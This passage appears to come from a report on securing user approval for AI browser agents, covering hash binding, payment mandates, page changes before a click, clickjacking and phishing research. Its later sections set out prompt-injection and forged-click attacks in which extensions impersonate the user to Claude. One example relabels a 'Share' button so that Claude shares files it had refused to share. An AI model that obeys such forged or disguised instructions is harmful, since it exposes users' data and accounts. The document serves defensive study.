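The buttons would read "Pay €240", "Choose the refundable room" and "Cancel". The second button matters because the user may want the hotel but not this rate. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study asked for a similar option because they could only accept or reject the agent's suggestion when it stopped for approval. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for developers, can also let a person change an action's details before it goes ahead, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

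The email to Ana would get a separate preview showing her full address, the text and the attachment. The preview would also list the messages the agent had used to write the email. If that list contained anything besides the hotel's confirmation, the user would have a reason to look more closely.

When the user presses "Pay €240", they accept the specific offer shown in the preview. If the price or the terms change before the agent pays, that acceptance no longer applies. The browser can copy the hotel's terms accurately, but it can't guarantee that the hotel will honour them or tell whether the user read them before accepting.

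## Making sure the approved action is the one carried out

A user can read an accurate preview, press "Pay €240" and still get a different booking if something changes before the agent pays. Binding guards against this by tying an approval to the exact details shown, so a changed action needs a new approval. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the action an agent carries out can differ from the one the user approved. In their design, the gate that releases an action binds each approval to the details the person reviewed.

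### Binding the hotel payment

Ordinary software should do the binding, because a hijacked language model could approve its own changes. For the hotel, it could work like this:

1. The browser collects the payment details from the hotel's checkout and puts them in a record.
2. It draws the preview from that record, so the user sees the same values that the browser will check later.
3. When the user presses "Pay €240", the browser computes a hash of the record. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, and with a good one nobody can in practice find two different records that give the same code.
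4. Just before the agent pays, the browser builds a new record from the live checkout and computes its hash.
5. If the hashes match and the approval is unexpired and unused, the payment goes ahead. Otherwise, the browser refuses and shows the user a new preview.

In symbols, the browser allows the payment only if:

H(record now) = H(record approved), time now ≤ expiry, and the one-time number is unused

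| Field in the record | Value | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The hotel and its web address | Paying someone else |
| Amount | €240 in total | A higher charge |
| Stay | Double room, two nights, with the dates | Another room or other dates |
| Terms | The full text of the cancellation terms | Stricter terms after the approval |
| Card | The card ending in 4417 | Charging a different card |
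| Expiry | Ten minutes after the approval | Using an old approval next week |
| One-time number | A random number from the browser | Paying twice on one approval |

Any field the designer leaves out of the record can change without breaking the match. If the record omits the cancellation terms, for example, the hotel could tighten them unnoticed. But recording the whole page would let a new advertisement void the approval.

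A hash also can't show whether a changed offer is better or worse. If the price falls to €235, strict binding still blocks the payment until the user approves it again, which most people would find silly. The browser could instead compare the fields one by one and accept any total up to €240. The user would then be approving a limit rather than an exact price, and the preview should make that clear.

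The hash alone is enough if the same browser stores and checks the approval. If the hotel or the bank has to check the approval, the user's device can sign the hash with a private key. The agent must not be able to use that key, or it could sign a changed record itself.

### What you see is what you sign

The idea that people should sign exactly what they see comes from research on digital signatures. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen discussed it in their 1998 article *WYSIWYS?*, short for "what you see is what you sign". A smart card has no screen, so someone signing with one reads the document on a computer, which sends the data to the card. Malicious software on the computer can display one contract and send the card another, and the card will then produce a valid signature for the wrong contract.

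This problem can arise even on an uncompromised computer, because some documents can change their appearance without changing their data. A contract might contain a field that fetches a figure from another file. If the figure changes, the signature remains valid because the signed data contains only the instruction to fetch it. A preview that links to the hotel's cancellation terms has the same weakness if the record contains only the link. The hotel could rewrite the page, and the hash would still match.

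European payment law applies the principle to the amount and the payee. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, requires banks to use "dynamic linking" when they authenticate customers for remote electronic payments. Under the detailed rules, which took effect in September 2019, the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either makes the code invalid. This is why a banking app shows something like "Pay €240 to the hotel" before it asks for a fingerprint. Payment companies may skip the check for some payments, including many of €30 or less.

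Dynamic linking would stop an agent from sending the €240 to somebody else, but not from paying the right hotel the right amount for the wrong weekend, because the code does not cover the dates, the room or the terms.

Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification, brings this kind of check into the browser. The user first registers a passkey with the bank. At checkout, the hotel's page asks the browser to confirm a payment, and the browser itself shows a dialog with the payee, the amount and the card. The user confirms with a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device signs those details together with a one-time value from the bank. The bank then compares the signed details with the payment it is about to make. The design suits browser agents fairly well, because an agent that clicks in a web page can't supply the fingerprint. Like dynamic linking, though, it covers only the payment, not the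 cancellation terms.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from the exchange Bybit. Bybit's own staff signed the transaction, and the thieves did not break the cryptography.

The staff were making a routine transfer from a "cold" wallet, which an exchange keeps offline for safety. Several people had to sign the transfer, using a web application called Safe{Wallet}. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and one of the signers, said they had all seen the correct address on Safe's real website. But the message they signed changed the program that controlled the wallet, which gave the thieves control of the money.

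Sygnia, a security company that investigated for Bybit, traced this to malicious code in the files that Safe's website sent to its visitors. The attackers had planted the code two days earlier and written it to act only on transactions from particular wallets, including Bybit's. Two minutes after the theft, someone replaced the files with clean ones. Safe reported that the attackers got in through a developer's compromised computer, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

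Requiring several signatures protects against a careless or dishonest signer, but here every signer relied on the same altered page. The separate hardware devices they used to sign could have given them an independent view, but for a transaction this complicated, such devices typically show codes that few people can interpret. A check on a second screen only helps if that screen describes the transaction's effect in terms the signer understands.

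A hash would not have helped either if the compromised page had computed it. The program that displays the details must also sign them, or at least be as hard to tamper with as the program that does. An agent that writes its own preview and then submits the payment through another tool does not meet this condition.

### Mandates for agents that pay

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give agents a standard way to prove what a user has authorized. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, centers on the mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays.

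AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Both the checks and the "trusted surface", the screen on which the user approves a mandate, therefore have to run in ordinary code with fixed rules.

#### When the user is present

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase that would go like this for the hotel:

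1. The agent puts the booking together, and the hotel returns a checkout with its own signature, which signals that it will honour the offer.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays them, confirms the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs.
4. The user's wallet provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
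5. The hotel checks the checkout mandate against its current offer, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the signed payment details to include the payee, the amount, the card and a transaction number. That number is the hash of the hotel's signed checkout, and the checkout mandate contains the same hash. A thief who stole the payment mandate could not use it for another purchase, because the hash would not match. The hash would also not match if the hotel had changed its offer since the user approved it.

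The checkout hash covers everything in the hotel's offer, which is more than dynamic linking requires. AP2's *Glossary* describes dynamic linking as a way to ensure consent to details like the amount and payee. AP2's example of a checkout, for a pair of shoes, includes the return policy. But the protocol leaves the contents of the checkout to other standards, so a hotel's signed offer might list only "double room, €240", and the hash would not cover the cancellation terms. An expiry time is also optional, according to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*.

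*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, points out that the signature can come from the user's own credential or from a key held by a trusted agent provider. With a provider's key, the hotel relies on the provider's assurance that the user agreed. AP2 also allows the company that makes the agent to supply the trusted surface, which is convenient but means that one compromised company could alter both the display and the signature. After Bybit, it seems safer to treat the completed records as evidence of what someone signed than as evidence of what the user saw, which is how the specification describes them.

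#### When the user is absent

A user may also want the agent to buy later, for instance when a refundable room becomes available for under €300. The final details aren't known yet, so the user signs "open" mandates that contain limits. For payments, AP2 defines limits on the payee, the amount, the card and the date, and a total budget for repeated purchases. For the checkout, it defines lists of permitted sellers and items. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief can't use them without the matching private key.

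When the agent finds a room, it signs "closed" mandates with its own key and sends both sets. The hotel and the payment companies then check that the purchase falls within the limits. If the hotel can't tell, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final details.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The final checkout and payment | Limits on both |
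| Who signs the final details | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | The agent |
| What the others check | That the details match | That the details fall within the limits |

The limits are weaker than binding because many purchases can satisfy them. If the permitted items include every double room, the non-refundable one at €240 qualifies even though the user wanted a refundable one. The hotel could prevent this by giving each rate its own item number, so that the user's mandate could list only the refundable rate. According to AP2, an agent under an attacker's influence may choose badly, and the limits only contain the damage, so a hotel that manipulated the agent could still charge €299.

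Ensuring that a mandate is used only once is another weak point. AP2 forbids an agent to sign several purchases under one open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. But this rule depends on compliance by the agent, which may itself be the attacker. The payment companies are better placed to enforce the rule, but AP2 makes it optional for them to reject overlapping mandates. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) studies failures in which someone reuses a mandate or moves it into the wrong context. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) lists further work on simultaneous use and on manipulating the decision to authorize.

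#### Verifiable Intent and the card networks

*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. It specifies a format for evidence that an agent stayed within the user's instructions. It has two modes, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026, draft 0.1) gives typical lifetimes for each. In one, the user approves the final details, and the approval lasts about 15 minutes. In the other, the user signs limits in advance that last from 24 hours to 30 days, and the agent's final signature under them lasts about five minutes. Thirty days suits someone waiting for a price to fall, but it's long enough for the user to change their mind or forget about the task.

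The draft separates limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the seller, from descriptions given for information, such as a product's brand, colour or size. If "refundable" appeared only in a description, an agent could book the non-refundable room and still pass every automatic check.

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry group behind passkeys), writes that Google and Mastercard have contributed both schemes to the alliance for standardization. In August 2026, AP2's documentation still listed AP2 as version 0.2. Shops and agents can already declare support for AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping, but the mandates apply only if both sides do so, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has released its own draft framework for card payments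 by agents. The framework would let the companies involved in a payment see information about what the consumer had authorized, which they do not routinely exchange today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### When the page changes before the click

Most websites do not use mandates, so a browser agent usually pays by clicking a button on a page. After looking at the page, the agent takes a few seconds to work out what to do, and the page can change before it clicks. Security researchers call this weakness "time of check to time of use". The problem is decades old in ordinary software, but *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review published in July 2026, lists only two papers on it for agents.

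Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the failure precisely. Let *s*₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks and *s*₂ its state when the agent acts. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the button or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when:

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂)

Some changes to a page are harmless, such as a photograph loading. A change is a problem if the same click would press a different button, or if the same button would charge a different price.

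They tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built scenarios and five real websites. In some scenarios the layout changed, for instance when a subscription pop-up appeared where a link had been. In others the data changed. One agent's task was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. In the rest, something expired, such as a login code.

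All ten agents failed on at least one of these kinds of change. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit the wrong target when the layout moved. Agents that picked a button by its identity in the page's code often avoided this, but they had no protection against a new price on the same button. The study did not include the main commercial browser agents, and its purpose-built pages changed on a schedule meant to catch the agent. It therefore shows that the weakness is widespread but doesn't measure how often it costs people money.

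Agents that use other tools have the same gap. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar, then book a meeting after someone else has taken the slot. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and judged that 56 could go wrong in this way. They based this on reading the sequence of steps, not on attacking the agents.

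#### Checking again, holding still and asking again

The simplest defence is to check the page again immediately before acting. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that starts when the agent looks at a page and records changes to its text, structure and layout. If it has recorded any change by the time the agent is ready to click, it cancels the click and alerts the user. This shortens the time in which the page can change unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, and they report substantially fewer unintended actions.

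For changes that happen at random, the benefit is easy to estimate. If a price changes once every *T* seconds on average, the chance of at least one change during a gap of *w* seconds is:

P(change) = 1 − e^(−*w*/*T*)

Suppose the price changes once an hour. A user who takes 33 seconds over the preview, the median for Hossain and colleagues' ledger, has a 0.9% chance of approving an outdated price. If only a tenth of a second passes between checking the price and acting, the chance of acting on an outdated price is about 0.003%. The agent therefore needs to check the price again after the user approves. These figures assume that the price changes at random times, but a dishonest website can choose when to change it.

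On many hotel sites, the monitor might also keep the agent from ever clicking, because a clock counting down the seconds left to claim a discount changes the text constantly. Binding avoids this problem because the browser can ignore the clock and compare only the fields the user approved and the button that the click will hit. The monitor also doesn't look inside embedded frames from other origins, so it would miss changes in another company's payment form.

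The agent could instead act on a state that can't change. Operating systems do this by keeping a fixed reference to a file, so that nobody can substitute another file under the same name. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent has no standard way to freeze a web page while it thinks. Even if it could, the price might still change, because the hotel sets it on its own server, but the hotel can freeze the offer. AP2's signed checkout does roughly this. Many web services use a simpler method, in which a request includes the version of the data it relies on and the server refuses the request if that version is out of date.

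Lilienthal and Hong tried merging the check and the action into one operation, which cut the average gap between them in the Slack tasks from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Their other measures had smaller effects. Rewording the user's request reduced risky plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector found only 14% of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans. With all three measures combined, the share of completed runs containing the weakness fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of perhaps three tasks out of 66. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, but a better model would not remove the delay between the check and the action.

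If the details have changed, the agent has to ask again, and the new preview should start with what changed: "The total has risen from €240 to €265 since you approved it." If the agent showed the same preview with one new number, the user would have to find the change, and people are bad at comparing details.

### A bad action, faithfully carried out

Binding ensures that the agent does what the user approved, whether or not the decision was a good one. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people often approved unsafe requests even when they saw the exact details, and an agent with perfect binding would have carried out those requests exactly as shown. In the invoice example, binding would guarantee that the auditor received the same report.csv that the user had approved, including the raw rows.

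A signed mandate may leave a careless user worse off. Someone who pressed a vague "Continue" could reasonably argue that they never agreed to a non-refundable room. With a mandate, the hotel could produce a signed record that includes the cancellation terms, and the user could say only that they hadn't read them. Both AP2 and Verifiable Intent are meant to provide evidence for disputes, though neither settles who bears the loss.

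## Fake and obscured interfaces

A user can read every line of a preview and still approve the wrong payment if someone has tampered with the screen. Suppose an attacker covers the €240 total in a genuine payment form with "€140" but leaves the "Pay" button visible. A user who presses the button will think they are paying €140 but will pay €240.

A click is good evidence of approval only if the user saw the real control (display integrity) and a person made the click (input authenticity). The user and the system must also correctly identify each other, because the user may be typing to an imitation of the assistant, or the assistant may be following text that the user did not write.

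### Clickjacking

In clickjacking, a web page tricks the user into clicking a control that belongs to another site. For instance, the page puts a fully transparent Facebook "Like" button over a "claim your free iPad" button. The user clicks to get the iPad and "likes" the attacker's page instead.

In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues argue that display integrity alone does not prevent this. The cursor must also be where it appears to be, and the user needs time to see what is under it. In February 2012 they tested attacks on these two guarantees with 2,064 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

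One test page played a loud advertisement with a "skip this ad" link and drew a fake cursor some distance from the real one. When people clicked the link with the fake cursor, the real cursor was over a button that gave the site access to their webcam. Another page asked for a double click. After the first click, it opened a Google permission window under the cursor, so the second click granted access to the user's Google data.

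| Attack | Protection | People who clicked the permission button |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cursor | None | 31 of 72 |
| Fake cursor | The page cannot hide the real cursor | 12 of 72 |
| Fake cursor | Everything else freezes when the real cursor comes near the button | 3 of 72 |
| Double click | None | 43 of 90 |
| Double click | The button ignores clicks for the first 250 milliseconds | 2 of 91 |
| Double click | The button ignores clicks for the first 500 milliseconds | 1 of 89 |
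| Double click | The user must move the cursor onto the button from outside | 0 of 88 |

When the page used no trick, 4 of 68 people still clicked the webcam button, so freezing the page removed nearly all of the attack's effect. The 43% success rate of the unprotected fake cursor may understate how effective it was, because only 51% of the comparison group tried to skip the advertisement. If the same share tried to skip it during the attack, the trick worked on about 84% of those who tried.

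These results also bear on the display rules of access control gadgets. The kernel draws the real cursor over a gadget, but one in six people followed the fake cursor even when the page could not hide the real one. The gadgets' delay of 200 milliseconds is slightly shorter than the delay that let two double clicks through.

#### Checking what is on the screen

To protect the control itself, Huang and colleagues proposed a check that works like this:

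1. A website marks a control as sensitive.
2. When the user clicks the control, the browser takes a screenshot of that part of the screen.
3. The browser draws the control by itself on a blank surface.
4. If the two images differ, the browser cancels the click.

Their prototype added at most 31 milliseconds to a click, which few people would notice. The main burden falls on websites, which have to mark their controls and can't use transparency in them. A simpler and more common defence lets a site block other sites from embedding its pages. But a company whose booking calendar appears on thousands of hotel sites would have to keep a list of them all. This defence also didn't stop the double-click attack, which opened Google's page in a separate window.

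Delays annoy users more, because the button doesn't respond until the delay ends. An attacker can also get around a delay by inventing a reason for the user to wait before clicking. The rule about moving the cursor onto the button avoids both problems, but it doesn't work on touchscreens, which have no cursor.

#### A visible button in a game

The third attack was a game in which people clicked buttons as fast as they could, with a $100 prize on offer. One of the buttons was a "Like" button. When the game used a fake cursor and careful timing, 83 of 84 people clicked it. In another version, the "Like" button appeared as the next target, with nothing hidden or moved, and again 83 of 84 people clicked it.

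Huang and colleagues then combined several defences, including freezing and half-second delays. Only 3 of 73 people clicked the button the first time their cursor reached it, but 45 clicked it eventually. Most of the 45 had moved the cursor on and off the button first, so they had probably seen it. Some later said they had not clicked it, although the logs recorded their clicks.

The game shows that people will click a genuine, visible control for reasons unrelated to what it does, although the defences were not meant to stop deliberate clicks. Roesner and colleagues worried about a similar case, a tic-tac-toe game made from real location gadgets.

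The W3C later drafted a specification that relied on this kind of check. In 2014, researchers bypassed it with five attacks on human perception that succeeded 20% to 99% of the time.

### Invisible screens on Android

On a phone, one app may be able to draw over another. A malicious app can use such an overlay to hide a permission dialog, or to put a fake keyboard over the real one and record a password. Phone makers have responded with checks for anything that covers a sensitive control.

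In *TapTrap*, Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025) got around these checks with the animations Android plays when it switches between apps. A malicious app can open another app, or a permission dialog, with an animation that leaves it almost transparent. The new screen is on top and receives the user's taps, but the user still sees the old one. TU Wien Informatics describes a demonstration game in which people collect points by tapping bugs. The game places each bug where the attacker needs a tap on the invisible app.

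A check for overlays detects nothing because nothing covers the dialog. Comparing screenshots would probably work better, since it tests what is visible and not which screen is on top. Android could also ignore taps until the animation ends, but this would make the phone feel slower.

The malicious app needs no permissions, and the attack worked on Android 15. Of 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store, 76.3% were vulnerable to the attack, though the researchers found none using it. In a small test with 20 people, everyone missed at least one version of the attack, though not necessarily every version.

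### Windows drawn inside a page

A page can also draw a control that looks like part of the browser. In a picture-in-picture attack, the page contains an image of a whole browser window, with its own address bar and padlock. The fake bar can show a bank's address while the real address bar above it shows the attacker's.

Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, asked 27 people to classify 12 websites as genuine or fraudulent. Their fake browser window, which users could drag inside the page, had a working padlock that displayed false certificate details. Participants judged it genuine 63% of the time, compared with 48% for a site with a lookalike address when the browser gave no warning.

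Some participants first read part of the browser's help file, which described the browser's phishing warnings and the green address bar that verified companies could get. The fake windows fooled this group more often than the control group. Several of them had concluded that every phishing page would trigger a warning, so they trusted pages without one. Because the groups were small, the difference is barely statistically significant.

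Only three participants identified all the fake windows. Two of them had tried a browser feature that the imitation lacked, and the third distrusted every pop-up. The participants knew that some of the sites were fake, and they were looking for signs of fraud, so someone booking a hotel would probably do worse.

Each user's browser could have a secret picture or an unusual appearance that attackers can't guess. This takes little effort to add, but the user has to notice when the picture is missing and then stop. In the experiment, fake windows in the wrong colour fooled people exactly as often as those in the right colour, although nobody had told the participants to look at the colour.

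An attacker can get the browser to record an approval by covering a real control, but not by imitating one. If the hotel's page draws a fake browser prompt and the user presses its "Pay" button, the click goes to the page, and the browser records no approval. The imitation can still collect a card number or password that the user types into it.

### Clicks that no person made

Showing the user an accurate permission prompt is of little use if software can press the approval button itself. Several security companies found this problem in Anthropic's products in 2026. All of the attacks needed another browser extension that could run scripts on Anthropic's website, claude.ai.

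Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, accepts some commands from claude.ai. In April, LayerX reported that the extension checked whether a message came from that site but not what had sent it, so any other extension could run a script there and give Claude instructions. LayerX used this to send emails and share a private file from Google Drive. When Claude asked for confirmation, the test extension kept replying "Yes, proceed" until Claude went ahead. The approvals therefore did not come from the user and were not tied to particular actions.

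Anthropic replied that it already knew of the problem. Its update of 6 May added approval prompts in Claude's side panel, but LayerX got around them by starting Claude in the mode that acts without asking. Anthropic also limited commands from the website to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

Another company, Manifold Security, then found that a script could start any of the nine tasks with a forged click, according to The Hacker News (2026). Browsers mark whether a click came from the user or from a script, but the extension did not check the mark. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task in the side panel, but with "Act without asking" turned on, the task ran immediately. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the list restricted which tasks could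 be requested but not who could request them.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem and that a complete fix was still pending. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 of the extension, released in July, and found that it still accepted forged clicks. Anthropic had issued no patch by 14 July, although Manifold says rejecting such clicks would take one line of code.

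In August, Anthropic took the extension out of beta and changed how approval works. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that a classifier now checks each action against the user's original request and blocks any that do not match. Claude approves actions that it considers safe, unless the user switches this off. The announcement does not mention the forged click, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed it since July.

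If the flaw remains, the new default could make it worse. The classifier would compare the action with a request the user never made. For example, reading the mailbox would match a forged request to read it. Anthropic reports that, with all its safeguards on, no prompt injection attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. That is a strong result against instructions hidden in web content, but those attacks try to divert Claude from a genuine request, so the test doesn't show how Claude responds to a forged one.

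#### Approval buttons inside the attacker's page

Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, describes a similar attack on Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude on a computer. Dispatch also accepted commands from a logged-in session on claude.ai and showed its approval prompts on that web page. A test extension sent four requests in the user's name and pressed every "Allow" button that appeared. Claude was reluctant to install an unfamiliar software package but did so after another message in the user's name reassured it. The package only opened the Calculator, but it could have run something harmful. Weizman concludes that a logged-in session is not evidence that the user authorized a command.

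Anthropic told the researchers in October that it planned to retire Dispatch around the end of that month, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). In early November the researchers said the flaw was still open, and Anthropic stated on its help page that existing users could keep using the feature for now. The researchers had seen no real attacks.

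#### What a hardware check can do

Checking the browser's mark on each click takes almost no effort and would stop the simplest forgeries. However, software that controls a browser through its debugging interface can make clicks with the same mark as a person's. Browser agents often work this way, so the mark can't reliably distinguish the agent from its user.

A stricter system accepts only input from a physical mouse, keyboard or touchscreen, as the gadgets' kernel does. This would exclude people who control a computer by voice or from another machine, unless the system makes exceptions, which attackers could then try to exploit. The restriction also does not help if the extension can redraw the page around the button, because the extension can relabel "Allow" as "Close" and wait for the user to press it.

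### Imitation assistants and borrowed voices

A user may see an unaltered control, press it personally, and still be wrong about whose it is. SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* describes browser extensions that draw a copy of the assistant's sidebar. In one example, a user of Perplexity's Comet browser asks how to install Homebrew, a program for managing software on a Mac. The fake sidebar gives correct instructions except for one command, which lets the attacker control the computer.

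SquareX also demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT Atlas, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers*. The company says that Edge, Brave and Firefox are vulnerable too, but it sells protection against such extensions, so it benefits if the threat seems widespread. The user must first install the extension and give it permission to change web pages and store data, according to SC Media. Many ordinary extensions ask for similar permissions, so the request may not look suspicious.

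A false sidebar is particularly harmful because many users rely on the assistant to explain the page. Someone who doubts a hotel's cancellation terms might ask the sidebar about them, and the attacker would write the answer.

#### Text mistaken for the user's instruction

The opposite mistake happens when the assistant attributes someone else's text to the user. Some AI browsers use one box for both web addresses and requests to the assistant. In October 2025 the security company NeuralTrust reported that one of them, Atlas, treated pasted text as a request if it looked like a link but was not a valid address. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction in a false link and get the user to copy it into the box.

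Here the user pasted the text and could see at least some of it in the box. Display integrity and input authenticity can both hold even though the attacker wrote the words. If the text looks like an address but isn't a valid one, the browser could refuse to treat it as a request, or ask the user which they meant. It could also treat all pasted text as material to read and not as instructions, but then it wouldn't follow the long requests that people often write elsewhere and paste in.

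A flaw called ShadowPrompt let websites send instructions to Claude's Chrome extension as if the user had typed them, according to BeyondMachines. The extension trusted messages from every subdomain of claude.ai. Researchers reported the flaw in December 2025, and Anthropic fixed it the following month.

Forever Security, where Weizman works, found the same kind of misplaced trust in five browser products. In each, the built-in assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, and a malicious extension could insert its own code into that page. The malicious extension could direct the agents in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). In Chrome it could read files and turn on the camera. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in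 Edge on 2 July. The findings on the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account.

A better check would identify a message's sender as well as the page it came from. LayerX recommends signed requests and approvals that work once, for one action. The signing key must be kept where other extensions can't reach it, because a script that can use the key can sign its own requests.

### Moving the approval out of the page

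Many of these failures become less likely if the approval prompt is outside the web page. Browsers do not let pages draw over the address bar or click buttons in the browser's own windows. Ordinary extensions have similar limits. LayerX acknowledges that its test extension could not press the approval buttons in Claude's side panel, but in Dispatch the buttons were in a page the extension could control.

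A trusted display area protects the prompt from interference, but it takes up space, which is scarce on a phone, and users still have to recognize it. The picture-in-picture experiment suggests that many will accept a good copy drawn a few centimetres below the real one. A prompt that overlaps the address bar is harder to imitate because a page can't draw there, but a page in full-screen mode can draw a fake address bar along with the prompt.

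Asking for approval in a trusted area also doesn't protect the user if the system accepts approval elsewhere. For example, if permission requests appear in a side panel but a web page can start the agent in a mode that skips them, an attacker can use the web page to avoid the panel.

Confirmation on a second device, such as a phone, gives stronger separation because a malicious extension on the laptop can't press a button on the phone or cover what it displays. However, the user needs to have the phone at hand, each approval takes longer, and a small screen has less room for the cancellation terms.

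The second device must get its information from a source the attacker does not control. It must also display that information in terms the user understands, which the signing devices in the Bybit theft did not do. The system must refuse approvals that don't come from the second device. Dispatch was built for phones, but an attacker could send the same commands from the website.

### When the agent reads the false interface

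Most of these defences are designed for a person who is looking at the control. A half-second delay gives a person time to notice a change, but it doesn't help a user who has left the agent working in another tab. The agent may also press buttons that the user never sees.

An attacker can alter the page an agent is working in. LayerX found that Claude consistently refused to share an organization's Google Drive files with outsiders. The researchers then had their extension rename the "Share" button "Request feedback" and told Claude to click it. Claude did so and shared the file. The button might well have passed a screenshot check, because it was fully visible and only its label was false.

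A user watching the page would have seen the same label, and one reading a summary might have read that Claude had requested feedback on a document, which sounds harmless. But the website's server received a request to share a file, so Google Drive could ask for confirmation in a separate window that names the file and the recipient. This works only if neither the extension nor the agent can press the confirmation button.

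A preview in a trusted area can have the same problem. If an extension changes €240 to €140 on the page and the browser copies the price from there, the preview will show the wrong price. A checkout signed by the hotel, as in AP2, would still contain the real price, because the extension can't change it without invalidating the signature. The browser therefore has to build the preview from the signed checkout, not the page.

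## What people notice and understand on a screen

A preview built from the hotel's signed checkout shows the right price, but it helps only if the user reads it. Even when the display is genuine and complete, agreement still depends on the user looking at the cancellation terms, noticing the word "non-refundable", and understanding what it could cost them. Researchers have tested these steps with phishing pages, permission screens and web addresses, and more recently with AI agents.

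### Looking and noticing

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, showed 22 university students and staff websites and asked which were fraudulent. Of the 19 scored sites, 12 were fake. Participants judged 11.6 of the 19 correctly on average, when guessing would have given 9 or 10.

Five participants relied entirely on the page's content, such as its logo and layout, and later confirmed that they never look at the address bar. They got the five lowest scores. But looking at the address was often not enough. The most convincing fake copied the Bank of the West home page and had two v's in its address instead of a "w". It fooled 20 people, including a customer of the bank who knew a lot about security and had checked the address. Only one person spotted the double "v". The 20 were also more confident than the two who got it right, averaging 4.2 on a five-point scale compared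 with 3.0.

All the participants knew that some sites might be fake, and their only task was to spot the fakes, so they probably did better than people do in ordinary life. As Dhamija and colleagues point out, an experiment like this can't test inattention.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) had 67 customers of one bank look up harmless facts in an online account, such as whether the number of pennies in the balance was odd or even. Some used their own accounts, while others played the role of a customer. At three successive logins, the researchers made the bank's page look increasingly suspicious.

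| Change to the login page | Entered the password, all participants | Entered the password, own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The signs of an encrypted connection disappeared | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| A maintenance notice replaced the picture the customer had chosen | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page warning replaced the login page | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The chosen picture was the kind of secret sign that might expose an imitation browser window. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it, but nearly all of them logged in anyway. The full-page warning worked much better, probably because people had to deal with it before they could continue. However, the three changes always came in the same order, so some people may already have been suspicious by the third.

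A password entry does not show whether the person failed to look or looked without noticing. Eye tracking can distinguish the two somewhat better. Sobey and colleagues used it to study the signs that browsers displayed for verified companies, and found that these signs had little effect on what people did.

### Understanding permissions and addresses

People who notice a message may still misunderstand it. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied both noticing and understanding in *Android Permissions*, when Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. People may overstate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones. Four looked at the permissions, almost the same proportion as in the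 survey. Ten others knew about the list but skipped it, and the remaining ten had never noticed it.

The survey also included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. Of the 302 people who answered all three, only eight got them all right, and the average score was 21%. Many seem to have relied on the large heading rather than the smaller text below it. For example, permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 32% thought it let an app charge their credit card, while 35% knew it let the app place calls.

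Those who said they had looked at permissions did somewhat better, with 30% of their answers correct. The two results give a rough estimate for part of the chain:

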